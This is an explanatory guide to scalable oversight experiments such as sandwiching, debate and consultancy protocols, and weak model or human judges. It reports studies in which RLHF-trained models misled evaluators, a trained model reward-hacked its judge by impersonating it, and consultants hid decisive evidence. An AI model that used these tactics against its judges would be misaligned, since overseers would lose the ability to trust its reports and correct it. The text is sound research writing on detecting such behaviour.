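# How to run scalable oversight experiments that measure methods fairly

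## What an oversight experiment tries to show

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting reliable judgements about an AI system's work from people or models less capable than that system. The problem arises from the way developers train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, a person or a second model scores its answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people give the scores and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. The procedure uses only the score, so a wrong answer that the scorer mistakes for a right one also becomes more likely.

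Irving, Christiano and Amodei pointed out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that human feedback can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this failure by comparing people's assessments of a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval went up after RLHF, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering when the training reward was specific to that task.

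The usual remedy is to give the weak judge help, often from the strong model itself. We need experiments to find out whether this help works, and they are awkward to run.

### Testing a method where someone knows the answer

Suppose a group wants to test whether its method lets engineers judge a proof that no mathematician can follow. The engineers apply the method and accept the proof. Nobody can check the proof independently, so this direct test provides no trusted answer to compare with their verdict and can't show whether they were right.

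*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) formalised a way round this called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra had proposed it under that name in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019. The experimenter picks a task on which the model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists.

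The design involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most of the skill and knowledge the task needs, but does not reliably use it when simply asked. The experts could supervise the model properly, so they may take part only at the end of each cycle, when they assess how well the non-experts did. Until then, they may not advise or correct anyone, and the non-experts may not consult anything experts have already written.

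Bowman and colleagues illustrate the rule with medical advice. A large language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much outdated and debunked material. The experiment tests whether people without medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. They might ask it the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable evidence. Clinicians then review the result.

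The non-experts may not get any help from experts, because they represent everyone, including specialists, at a time when models outperform the specialists and no one can supply the answers. If doctors had written the participants a checklist, the experiment would measure the checklist as well as the method. Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which the non-experts keep working on the model until they are convinced that it behaves well, and an outer loop, in which researchers revise the method based on the experts' assessment and start again. The aim is a method whose inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, because its eventual users will have no outer loop.

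Few experiments run the full design. Bowman and colleagues themselves relaxed it in two ways. Their participants talked to a fixed model instead of retraining it, and a data set with known answers replaced the expert panel. In this setup, people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) went further by replacing the non-experts with weaker language models, which made experiments cheaper and quicker. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) stays closer to the original design. Non-expert users guide a model as it writes a product requirements document, and experts judge how close the document comes to what the users intended.

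An experiment that relies on known answers is limited to questions that have them. This excludes judgements on which human experts disagree, because nobody can write an answer key for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research tasks in AI safety will include such judgements, for example how relevant an experiment is to deciding whether a model is scheming (behaving well in training only to gain power later).

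### Who speaks to the judge, and in what order

In a typical experiment, a weaker person or model, called the judge, assesses the answers or arguments of a more capable model, called the strong model, and gives a verdict. The strong model may have more information, skill, tools or time than the judge. A protocol is the set of rules for who tells the judge what, and in what order, before the verdict. Experimenters keep the correct answers in an answer key, which they hide from the judge and use only for scoring.

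The question "Is 1,007 a prime number?" can show how the main protocols differ. The answer is no, because 19 × 53 = 1,007. The judge in this example can multiply but has no time to look for factors.

| Protocol | Rule | What might happen on "Is 1,007 prime?" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (a baseline) | The judge answers without help. | The judge tries 2, 3, 5 and 7, finds no divisor and guesses "yes". |
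| Debate | Two strong models argue for opposing answers. | One argues "yes", since no prime up to 13 divides 1,007. The other argues "no" and offers 19 × 53. The judge multiplies and answers "no". |
| Assigned consultancy | One strong model argues for an answer it was given, which is wrong half the time. | A coin toss gives the model "yes". It lists the six primes up to 13, shows that each fails to divide 1,007, and keeps quiet about 19. |
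| Open consultancy | One strong model argues for the answer it chose itself. | The model finds the factors, chooses "no" and shows the multiplication. After a slip in its working it would have argued "yes" just as firmly. |
| Self-critique | The strong model answers and then criticises its own answer for the judge. | The model answers "yes", then points out that it stopped at 13 and that a full check must go on to 31. The judge withholds acceptance. |

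Every statement in the case for "yes" is true. The argument is misleading because it stops early, and a judge who doesn't know how far the check has to run will find nothing to object to. Experiments with human consultants had the same problem. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate tries to fix this by giving someone a reason to mention 19.

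The details vary between experiments. In the debate format that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Kenton and colleagues let the judge question the consultant, and they ran assigned consultancy twice on every question, once for each answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree. In a fuller form of self-critique, people also train the model that writes the critiques. Such critiques have helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, as Elasky and colleagues note, though the critics sometimes report problems that are not there.

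### Better verdicts and a better training signal

An oversight experiment can support two different claims. One is that a judge reaches better verdicts with the protocol than without it, and the other is that a model trained on those verdicts would become more truthful. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make much the same distinction between a mechanism that catches a model's false statements as it makes them and a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy. The first claim is enough for a person who only has to decide whether to accept one answer from one model, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats as a kind of consultancy. A developer who wants to turn verdicts into rewards needs the second claim.

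A protocol can raise the judge's accuracy without producing a useful training signal. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an imaginary protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the strong model picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. If the judge alone gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right and the strong model, left to choose, gets 90 right, OpenTrust raises the judge's score from 60 to 90. But the judge's verdicts add no information about which answers are true. If the verdicts are used as rewards, the ten wrong answers receive the same reward as the ninety right ones, so training does nothing to correct them. Nor would the reward correct the model if it later drifted towards answers that are easier to produce than true ones.

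Real judges can come close to this. In a 2024 study of open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They warned that training on such verdicts risks amplifying the consultant's mistakes.

Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the verdict matches the answer key, also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. For example, two judges could both be 80% accurate on 100 answers, half of them right. The first accepts all 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 20 of the 70 answers it rewards are wrong. The second rejects all 50 wrong answers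 and 20 right ones, so none of the answers it rewards are wrong. In three of the five pairings of strong model and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with open consultancy, and left the rate at which it rejected right answers roughly unchanged.

Training also changes the answers a judge has to evaluate, so a judge that handles a model's current answers well may do badly after the model has trained for a long time on what that judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and in these runs they used the correct answers only for measurement. When the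 judge read only the model's solution, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned tricks, including remarks that impersonated the judge. These remarks appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete.

In a second set of runs, the same model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution. The judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse as training continued. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest. The authors give more weight to the absence of a collapse, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

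This is direct but limited evidence for the second claim. Accuracy on final answers in mathematics is only a proxy for truthfulness. The result also depended on capping critiques at 150 words. In preliminary runs without a cap, the critic soon won almost every exchange by writing at length.

A trained model can also improve while its judge is being misled. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the trained model became more accurate even though its critic had learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. This is probably because a judge who rejects far too many answers can still steer a model towards the truth, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

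Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, observed in 2026 that most published work on debate bears on the first claim. In that work, a prompt tells the strong model to argue, but the model is not trained on the judge's verdicts, so the results can only be a proxy for what training would do.

### The choices every experimenter makes

Experimenters face much the same design choices whichever claim they are testing, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) illustrates several of them. A weaker judge consults stronger models on expert-level reasoning questions that are beyond its own ability and that the stronger models sometimes get wrong. The experiment compares debate with a protocol in which the two strong models try to resolve their disagreement together within five turns. In one baseline, the judge answers alone. In the other,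 the strong models each write five turns of argument without interacting, and the judge reads both sets in random order. The second baseline separates the benefit of interaction between the models from the benefit of having more advice.

A complete design needs an answer to each of these questions:

- What makes the judge weaker than the strong model? The experimenter can withhold information, use a less capable model or recruit people without the relevant training.
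- Which questions will the judge face? They need dependable answers, and they must be hard enough that the judge has some use for help.
- What is the comparison? Debate looks better beside a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time than beside one who is free to choose.
- How will the experimenter tell real checking from deference, in which the judge accepts the strong model's answer without having checked it?
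- What counts as success: more correct verdicts, fewer endorsements of wrong answers, a larger reward for arguing the truth, or a more accurate model after training?
- How hard does the strong model try to mislead the judge, and does it try because of a prompt or because training rewarded it for winning?
- Over what range of models does the experiment run, so that a trend with growing capability could show up?
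- Which prompts does each protocol use, in what order do the answers appear, how much computation does each side get, and how many questions does it take to tell a real difference from chance?

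## Hiding information from the judge

The most common way to make a judge weaker than the strong model is to withhold a text. The strong model reads a long story or article, and the judge has to answer a question about it from the strong model's arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the original. The judge can otherwise be as capable as the strong model. In the experiments with model judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo could argue both sides of a debate and also judge it.

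Hiding a text from the judge has practical advantages. The experimenter can remove the judge's disadvantage at any time by handing over the text, and the answer key is reliable because people who read the whole text have confirmed it. Khan and colleagues add that a judge without the text has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who has all the information can ignore them and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the text also let them use the most capable model available as the judge, which helped because weaker models had often given them confusing results.

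### One question, step by step

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a data set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The data set's makers had some people answer with unlimited time and others after only 45 seconds with the text. Experimenters typically keep the questions that every unhurried reader got right and most hurried readers got wrong. They also cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

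*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes one such question, about a story in which an alien ship carries off a group of people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers hired by Parrish and colleagues wrote the arguments below, and the procedure is the one Khan and colleagues used later.

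1. The judge reads the question and the two answers. Without the story, either could be right.
2. Two debaters read the story and write their opening arguments at the same time. The first quotes the machine's warning that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The second quotes the same warning and reasons that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters.
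3. Software removes punctuation and capital letters from each quotation and looks for an exact match in the story. It marks a match as verified and anything else as unverified. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.
4. The debaters answer each other. The first quotes the machine again: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The second objects that the first is hiding the masters' ill intent, and quotes a line that compares the humans to rabbits in a snare.
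5. The judge chooses an answer after the last round, and the experimenter compares it with the answer key.

Both debaters' quotations pass the check. The software can confirm that the words are in the story, but it can't check whether they support the conclusion or whether the story contains no bounty hunters. To assess the claim about bounty hunters, the judge has to notice that the second debater never quotes a line about them. The quotation in step 4 nearly settles the matter without any argument. The main dispute about these experiments is whether judges were helped by quotations like that one or by noticing what a debater failed to quote.

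### From no benefit to a large one

The first experiments on QuALITY found that debate did not help, but they did not fully hide the text from the judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts from the passage. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds per question and access to the full passage throughout. They had either the passage alone, the passage and the excerpts, or the passage, the excerpts and the arguments.

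Excerpts improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments.

The arguments may have failed because neither writer replied to the other, so Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments in the two-turn experiment. They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after they had also read the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

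In both experiments the judges were short of time, but they could look at the source. A crowd worker who doubted an excerpt could click on it and read the lines around it, which may have left little for an argument to add.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) showed the judge none of the passage except what the debaters quoted. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost 0.05 of a point for each extra round. Without some limit like this, the debaters could have kept quoting until the judge had read the whole passage.

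Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies (p = 0.04). They started with almost no idea of the answer, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect result would be about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were doubtful.

The ten-point difference is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would provide. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the group of participants changed over the same months. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already used.

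Khan and colleagues got better results from model debaters. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates ran for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per round for each debater and 300 for a consultant, so that judges read about the same amount under either protocol.

| Judge | No text and no help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Full text |
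|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

The human comparison between debate and consultancy uses 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. The 60% for unaided people is harder to compare with the other figures because Khan and colleagues measured it later, on a separate batch of 24 questions. For people with the full text, they used the 89% reported in the QuALITY paper, and expected the true figure for their own, more strictly selected questions to be higher.

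They had also looked for a benefit when no information was hidden from the judge, and found none. Arguments from GPT-4 did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, do better than when it answered directly on tasks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate beat simpler prompting methods on only one of ten data sets.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

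In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made this contrast the centre of a much larger experiment. They took nine data sets, gave each question two possible answers and sampled 128 questions from each set. The sets fall into three groups:

- On three tasks the strong model had an article that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the article was an expert's explanation of the right answer.
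- On five tasks both sides had the same information. These were MMLU, the ordinary version of GPQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) and GSM8KQA (school mathematics with solutions in code).
- The ninth task, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images, which both sides could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the strong model in the main runs. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The experiment took about five million model calls across all its variations. The table compares how each judge did with debate and when answering alone.

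| Judge | Text hidden (three tasks) | Nothing hidden (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, and debate made no significant difference to its accuracy on the image questions (p = 0.11). Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. But on the tasks with an article, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it just read the article.

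Where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the GPT-3.5 result is one of five comparisons without a hidden text, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require p to be below 0.01.

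They suggest that training may have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and select models to answer questions directly, so a model may answer well by itself and still judge debates poorly. Fine-tuning the judges would test this. Debate's good results when the article is hidden from the judge don't rule this explanation out, because a judge without the article is often close to guessing, and even a judge that is bad at evaluating debates can do better than that with a debate to read.

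These models are old, but the pattern has persisted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) keeps the debater fixed and varies the judge, and its results agree with the mixed findings of 2024 for tasks without an information gap. However, the 2026 training runs on competition mathematics described above withheld no source text from the judge, and adding a critic still kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. A null result with prompted models therefore doesn't show that a trained critic would be useless.

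### From a missing text to a missing skill

Experimenters who hide a text usually want to learn about a different gap. They expect future models to reason better than their supervisors, as well as to have read more. To conclude from a hidden-text experiment that debate would help such supervisors, one needs four premises:

1. Judges who lack the text reach better verdicts with debate than without it.
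2. They do so because the arguments help them check claims, and not only because the debaters hand them the evidence.
3. Debate can make up for a missing skill in the way it makes up for a missing text, by supplying what the judge lacks in pieces small enough for the judge to check.
4. Outside the experiment, something will do the work of the quotation checker, so that the strong model can't invent the pieces.

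The first premise has good support. Debate helped both human and model judges on QuALITY, and Kenton and colleagues found that it helped every judge except the weakest across their three hidden-text tasks.

The third premise is much less secure.

 

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding a text from the judge leaves its reasoning intact. Once the judge reads that the masters want to "question and examine" the passengers, it sees at once what this means for the bounty-hunter theory. But a judge who lacks a skill may see the decisive step and not recognise it. In the earlier example, a judge who can't multiply can't use 19 × 53 = 1,007.

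Kenton and colleagues found errors of this kind when they read 12 debates on the logic task PrOntoQA in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical mistake. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge made no use of it. These 12 failures can't show how common the problem is.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. They suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulators or experimental data instead of quotations. But a model also learns things in training that it can't trace to a source, and no tool can easily verify those.

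### Delivering evidence or checking it

The most specific objection is to the second premise. Kenton and colleagues suspect that most of the gain on QuALITY comes from the verified quotations and little from the arguments. On this view, debate helps the judge mainly because two opposing debaters each find passages that support their side.

Several findings support the objection. When Khan and colleagues let the experts send only quotations, the model judge did better than when it received both quotations and arguments. Arguments without quotations gave the worst results. This was true of both debate and consultancy. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people. Excerpts raised their accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the earlier literature, where debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage.

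Longer debates mostly don't help, which suggests that rebuttal matters little. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. This comparison can be used to estimate how much rebuttal adds. The experiment again used QuALITY.

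| Questions | One consultant | Two separate cases | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, nearly all of that gain came from hearing two separate cases. On the hard questions, hearing two cases accounted for 5.3 points, and rebuttal might explain the other 3.7. But rebuttal may not explain even that much, because judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, and debaters have little chance to reply in a single turn.

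The best evidence on the other side comes from Michael and colleagues, whose human consultants quoted more than their debaters did. Consultants quoted about 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for debaters, and consultancies ran for more rounds. By the end, a consultant had revealed 5.8% of the story on average, and a pair of debaters 3.5%. Yet judges were less accurate in consultancies, so the amount of evidence can't explain the benefit of debate. Michael and colleagues propose that a claim gains credibility when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't, which would apply to the claim that there are no bounty hunters.

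Their figures are also consistent with debate helping by improving the choice of evidence, perhaps without making the judge any better at weighing arguments. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one line that matters, and in 52% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to find that line.

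Most of the measured benefit on QuALITY seems to come from showing the judge quotations chosen by both sides. Human judges may get more out of the arguments than model judges do. Khan and colleagues ran their quotations-only version with a model judge, and the people in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could consult the passage, so neither group's results settle the question for people who can't see the text.

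### When the judge really can't see everything

Defenders of these experiments can reply that finding the right evidence is a large part of oversight, because a supervisor often can't read everything the model has read. Suppose a model has spent a day changing a large code base and reports that all its tests passed. Nobody is going to read the full log. If a second model finds the line where a test was switched off, the supervisor has the evidence they need, and simple software can confirm that the line is in the log.

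For work like this, a hidden-text experiment is fairly close to the real situation. Michael and colleagues make a related point about questions that draw on more material than a judge could study. Their judges did well after seeing a small fraction of the story, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on part of a much larger record.

The reply has limits, though. An accurate quotation from a story is true within the story, but a sentence from a scientific paper can be quoted accurately and still be false. The stories are also short compared with a research literature or a large code base, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for much larger bodies of evidence. The supervisor also still needs enough skill to see why the line in the log matters.

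### Which conditions to run

An experimenter who hides a text should report how the same judge scores on the same questions without any text or help, and how it scores with the full text. The first score shows whether the judge could already answer the questions without the text. Kenton and colleagues warn that models may already know the answers to many BoolQ questions, and models may have been trained on the old stories in QuALITY, which are in the public domain. The second score shows how much room there was to improve. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% without the text, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full text, so debate closed about 28 points of the 44-point gap. If the judge had scored 72% without text or help, the same 76% would have been a gain of only 4 points.

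Two further conditions help to show whether debate works by supplying evidence or by checking it. In one, the judge sees the quotations that both sides chose but none of their arguments. In the other, the judge has the full text and also reads the debate. If debate doesn't help a judge who has the text and enough time to read it, the earlier gain probably came from access to the text.

The experimenter should then repeat the test on tasks where nothing is hidden and the judge is weaker in some other way, keeping the protocols the same and the instructions as similar as the tasks allow. The two versions of GPQA are nearly a matched pair, since they use the same kind of question with and without a hidden article, but debaters who have the article are also better informed because it explains the right answer. If the method helps only when the text is hidden, the experimenter should claim only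 that it helps judges who can't read the source.

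## Weaker models and non-expert people as judges

A supervisor may have read everything the model has read and still be unable to tell whether its answer is right. To imitate this, experimenters show judges all the evidence and handicap them in some other way. Each handicap reproduces only some human limitations.

| Handicap | What it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller or older model | An overseer who knows less and reasons less well | Human biases and fatigue. A small model may also have learned from much the same text as the strong one, and make the same mistakes. |
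| Less time, or no step-by-step reasoning | An overseer with too many answers to check | A hurried judge could often find the answer with more time. An outclassed overseer could not. |
| No tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code | An overseer who can't repeat the model's tests | The judge may understand the subject as well as the strong model does. |
| A person without training in the subject | Missing expertise, together with real human habits and biases | Future overseers will probably include specialists who practise the work. |
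| A deliberately planted flaw, such as a false belief | One particular human bias | The experimenter has to think of the flaw, and a model may treat it as an instruction. |

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues for a broad capability gap between debaters and judges, rather than a single handicap such as missing tools. In its experiments, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were laypeople and eight models that ranked lower on public leaderboards. A broad gap includes differences in abilities like persuasion, but a leaderboard doesn't show how large the gap is on the questions being debated. The five commercial judge models already chose the right answer about 85% to 93% of the time without debate.

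The experimenters gave the model judges a flaw by writing false beliefs into their instructions. One was that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which makes a judge more likely to accept that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of questions correctly when its instructions contained false beliefs, compared with 91% when they contained true ones. After a debate, the misinformed Claude's accuracy fell to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Claude's result may mean that debate can't correct a false belief, or that Claude took the belief to be part of its assignment, since, unlike a mistaken person, it had been instructed to hold it.

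Human judges already have their own beliefs, so experimenters don't need to plant any. *Confirmation bias* describes the ideal judge as someone who has no prior view and doesn't know which answer the strong model favours, and notes that oversight experiments have rarely examined what happens when judges fall short of this. Human judges also create practical problems. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that evaluators paid per example have a reason to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots. If a lay judge does this, the experiment no longer tests oversight by a weak judge.

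### When a model can stand in for a person

Artificial sandwiching is a sandwiching experiment in which a weaker model replaces the non-experts. An experiment with people can take weeks to arrange, whereas a team with a working setup can try a new protocol on models within hours.

The substitute judge has to be too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to play its part in the protocol. The strong model also needs an incentive to mislead the judge. If it always tries to help, the judge does best by copying its answer, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. The usual form of debate avoids this by assigning one debater to argue for the wrong answer. In other protocols, the experimenter has to build in the conflict between the two models. For example, a weak chess program could consult a strong one that occasionally recommends a subtly losing move. Random bad moves would be easier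 to arrange, but the weak program would only have to learn to filter out noise.

Artificial sandwiching, which replaces non-expert people with a weaker model, loses part of the original purpose of sandwiching. Non-experts want something from the model they are overseeing and have to convey it clearly, but a weak model that chooses between two answers has nothing to convey unless the experimenter gives it a goal. Researchers also get no practice in instructing human judges. Artificial sandwiching is therefore most useful in early trials, where a team can discard protocols that clearly don't work before testing the rest on people.

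Sometimes, though, the weak model is the judge a developer plans to use, not a stand-in for a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects that having people oversee every action of a very powerful model will be too expensive. It describes delegating the work to cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the models they oversee. A developer with this plan should test the judge it intends to use. The results will then be directly relevant to the planned system, even if they don't hold for people.

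### Five pairs of strong model and judge

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in which the judge could see the whole problem. Each pair had a strong model and a weaker judge from the same developer. In their looser form of debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as the critic, and the judge labelled each proposed solution right or wrong. For comparison, it also labelled the same solutions in open consultancy.

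The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, and a solution had to pass hidden tests to count as correct. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and has to produce the exact output grid. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

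| Strong model / judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
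| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two, though a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected in those two. Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions that must both hold for debate to help.

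To help a judge, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. One test of this compared the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the labels of a judge who had seen only the problem and the solution. In the two pairs where the critic did not help, the critic and the judge were about equally good. In the other three, the critic was better, and with its help the judge scored within 3 points of the critic.

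The judge must also check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues used a questionnaire to review the judges' reasoning, including whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The last column of the table gives the results. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking and summarised the critic's speech instead.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compares two transcripts, one with a critic and one without, for a problem that asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the other transcript, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that three nodes always give a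 sum of at least 5, and rejected the program.

In a gpt-oss transcript, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, but its entry for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program didn't contain. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that is well supported within their own experiments. Both conditions failed in each of the two pairs without a gain, so we can't tell from the results whether one failure would have been enough to prevent a gain. The three pairs with a gain were also the most capable, so debate may simply need a fairly capable judge. The explanation also concerns critics who are free to agree, and doesn't apply directly to debates in which both models argue for assigned answers.

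### Measuring the gap before the experiment

The difference in how many tasks each model solves alone is a poor measure of the gap between them, though experimenters often use it. Among the pairs in the table, a larger difference did not mean that debate helped more. In the larger Qwen pair, the strong model solved 8.5 points more than the judge, and debate added 14.0 points. The gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.7 points, but debate added 1.4. The smaller Qwen pair had a wider gap, 13.2 points, and debate added nothing.

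A solo score measures whether the judge can find an answer, but in the experiment the judge has to recognise a correct one. Someone who can't find the factors of 1,007 can still check that 19 times 53 equals 1,007. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight on its own, yet it made good use of a critic.

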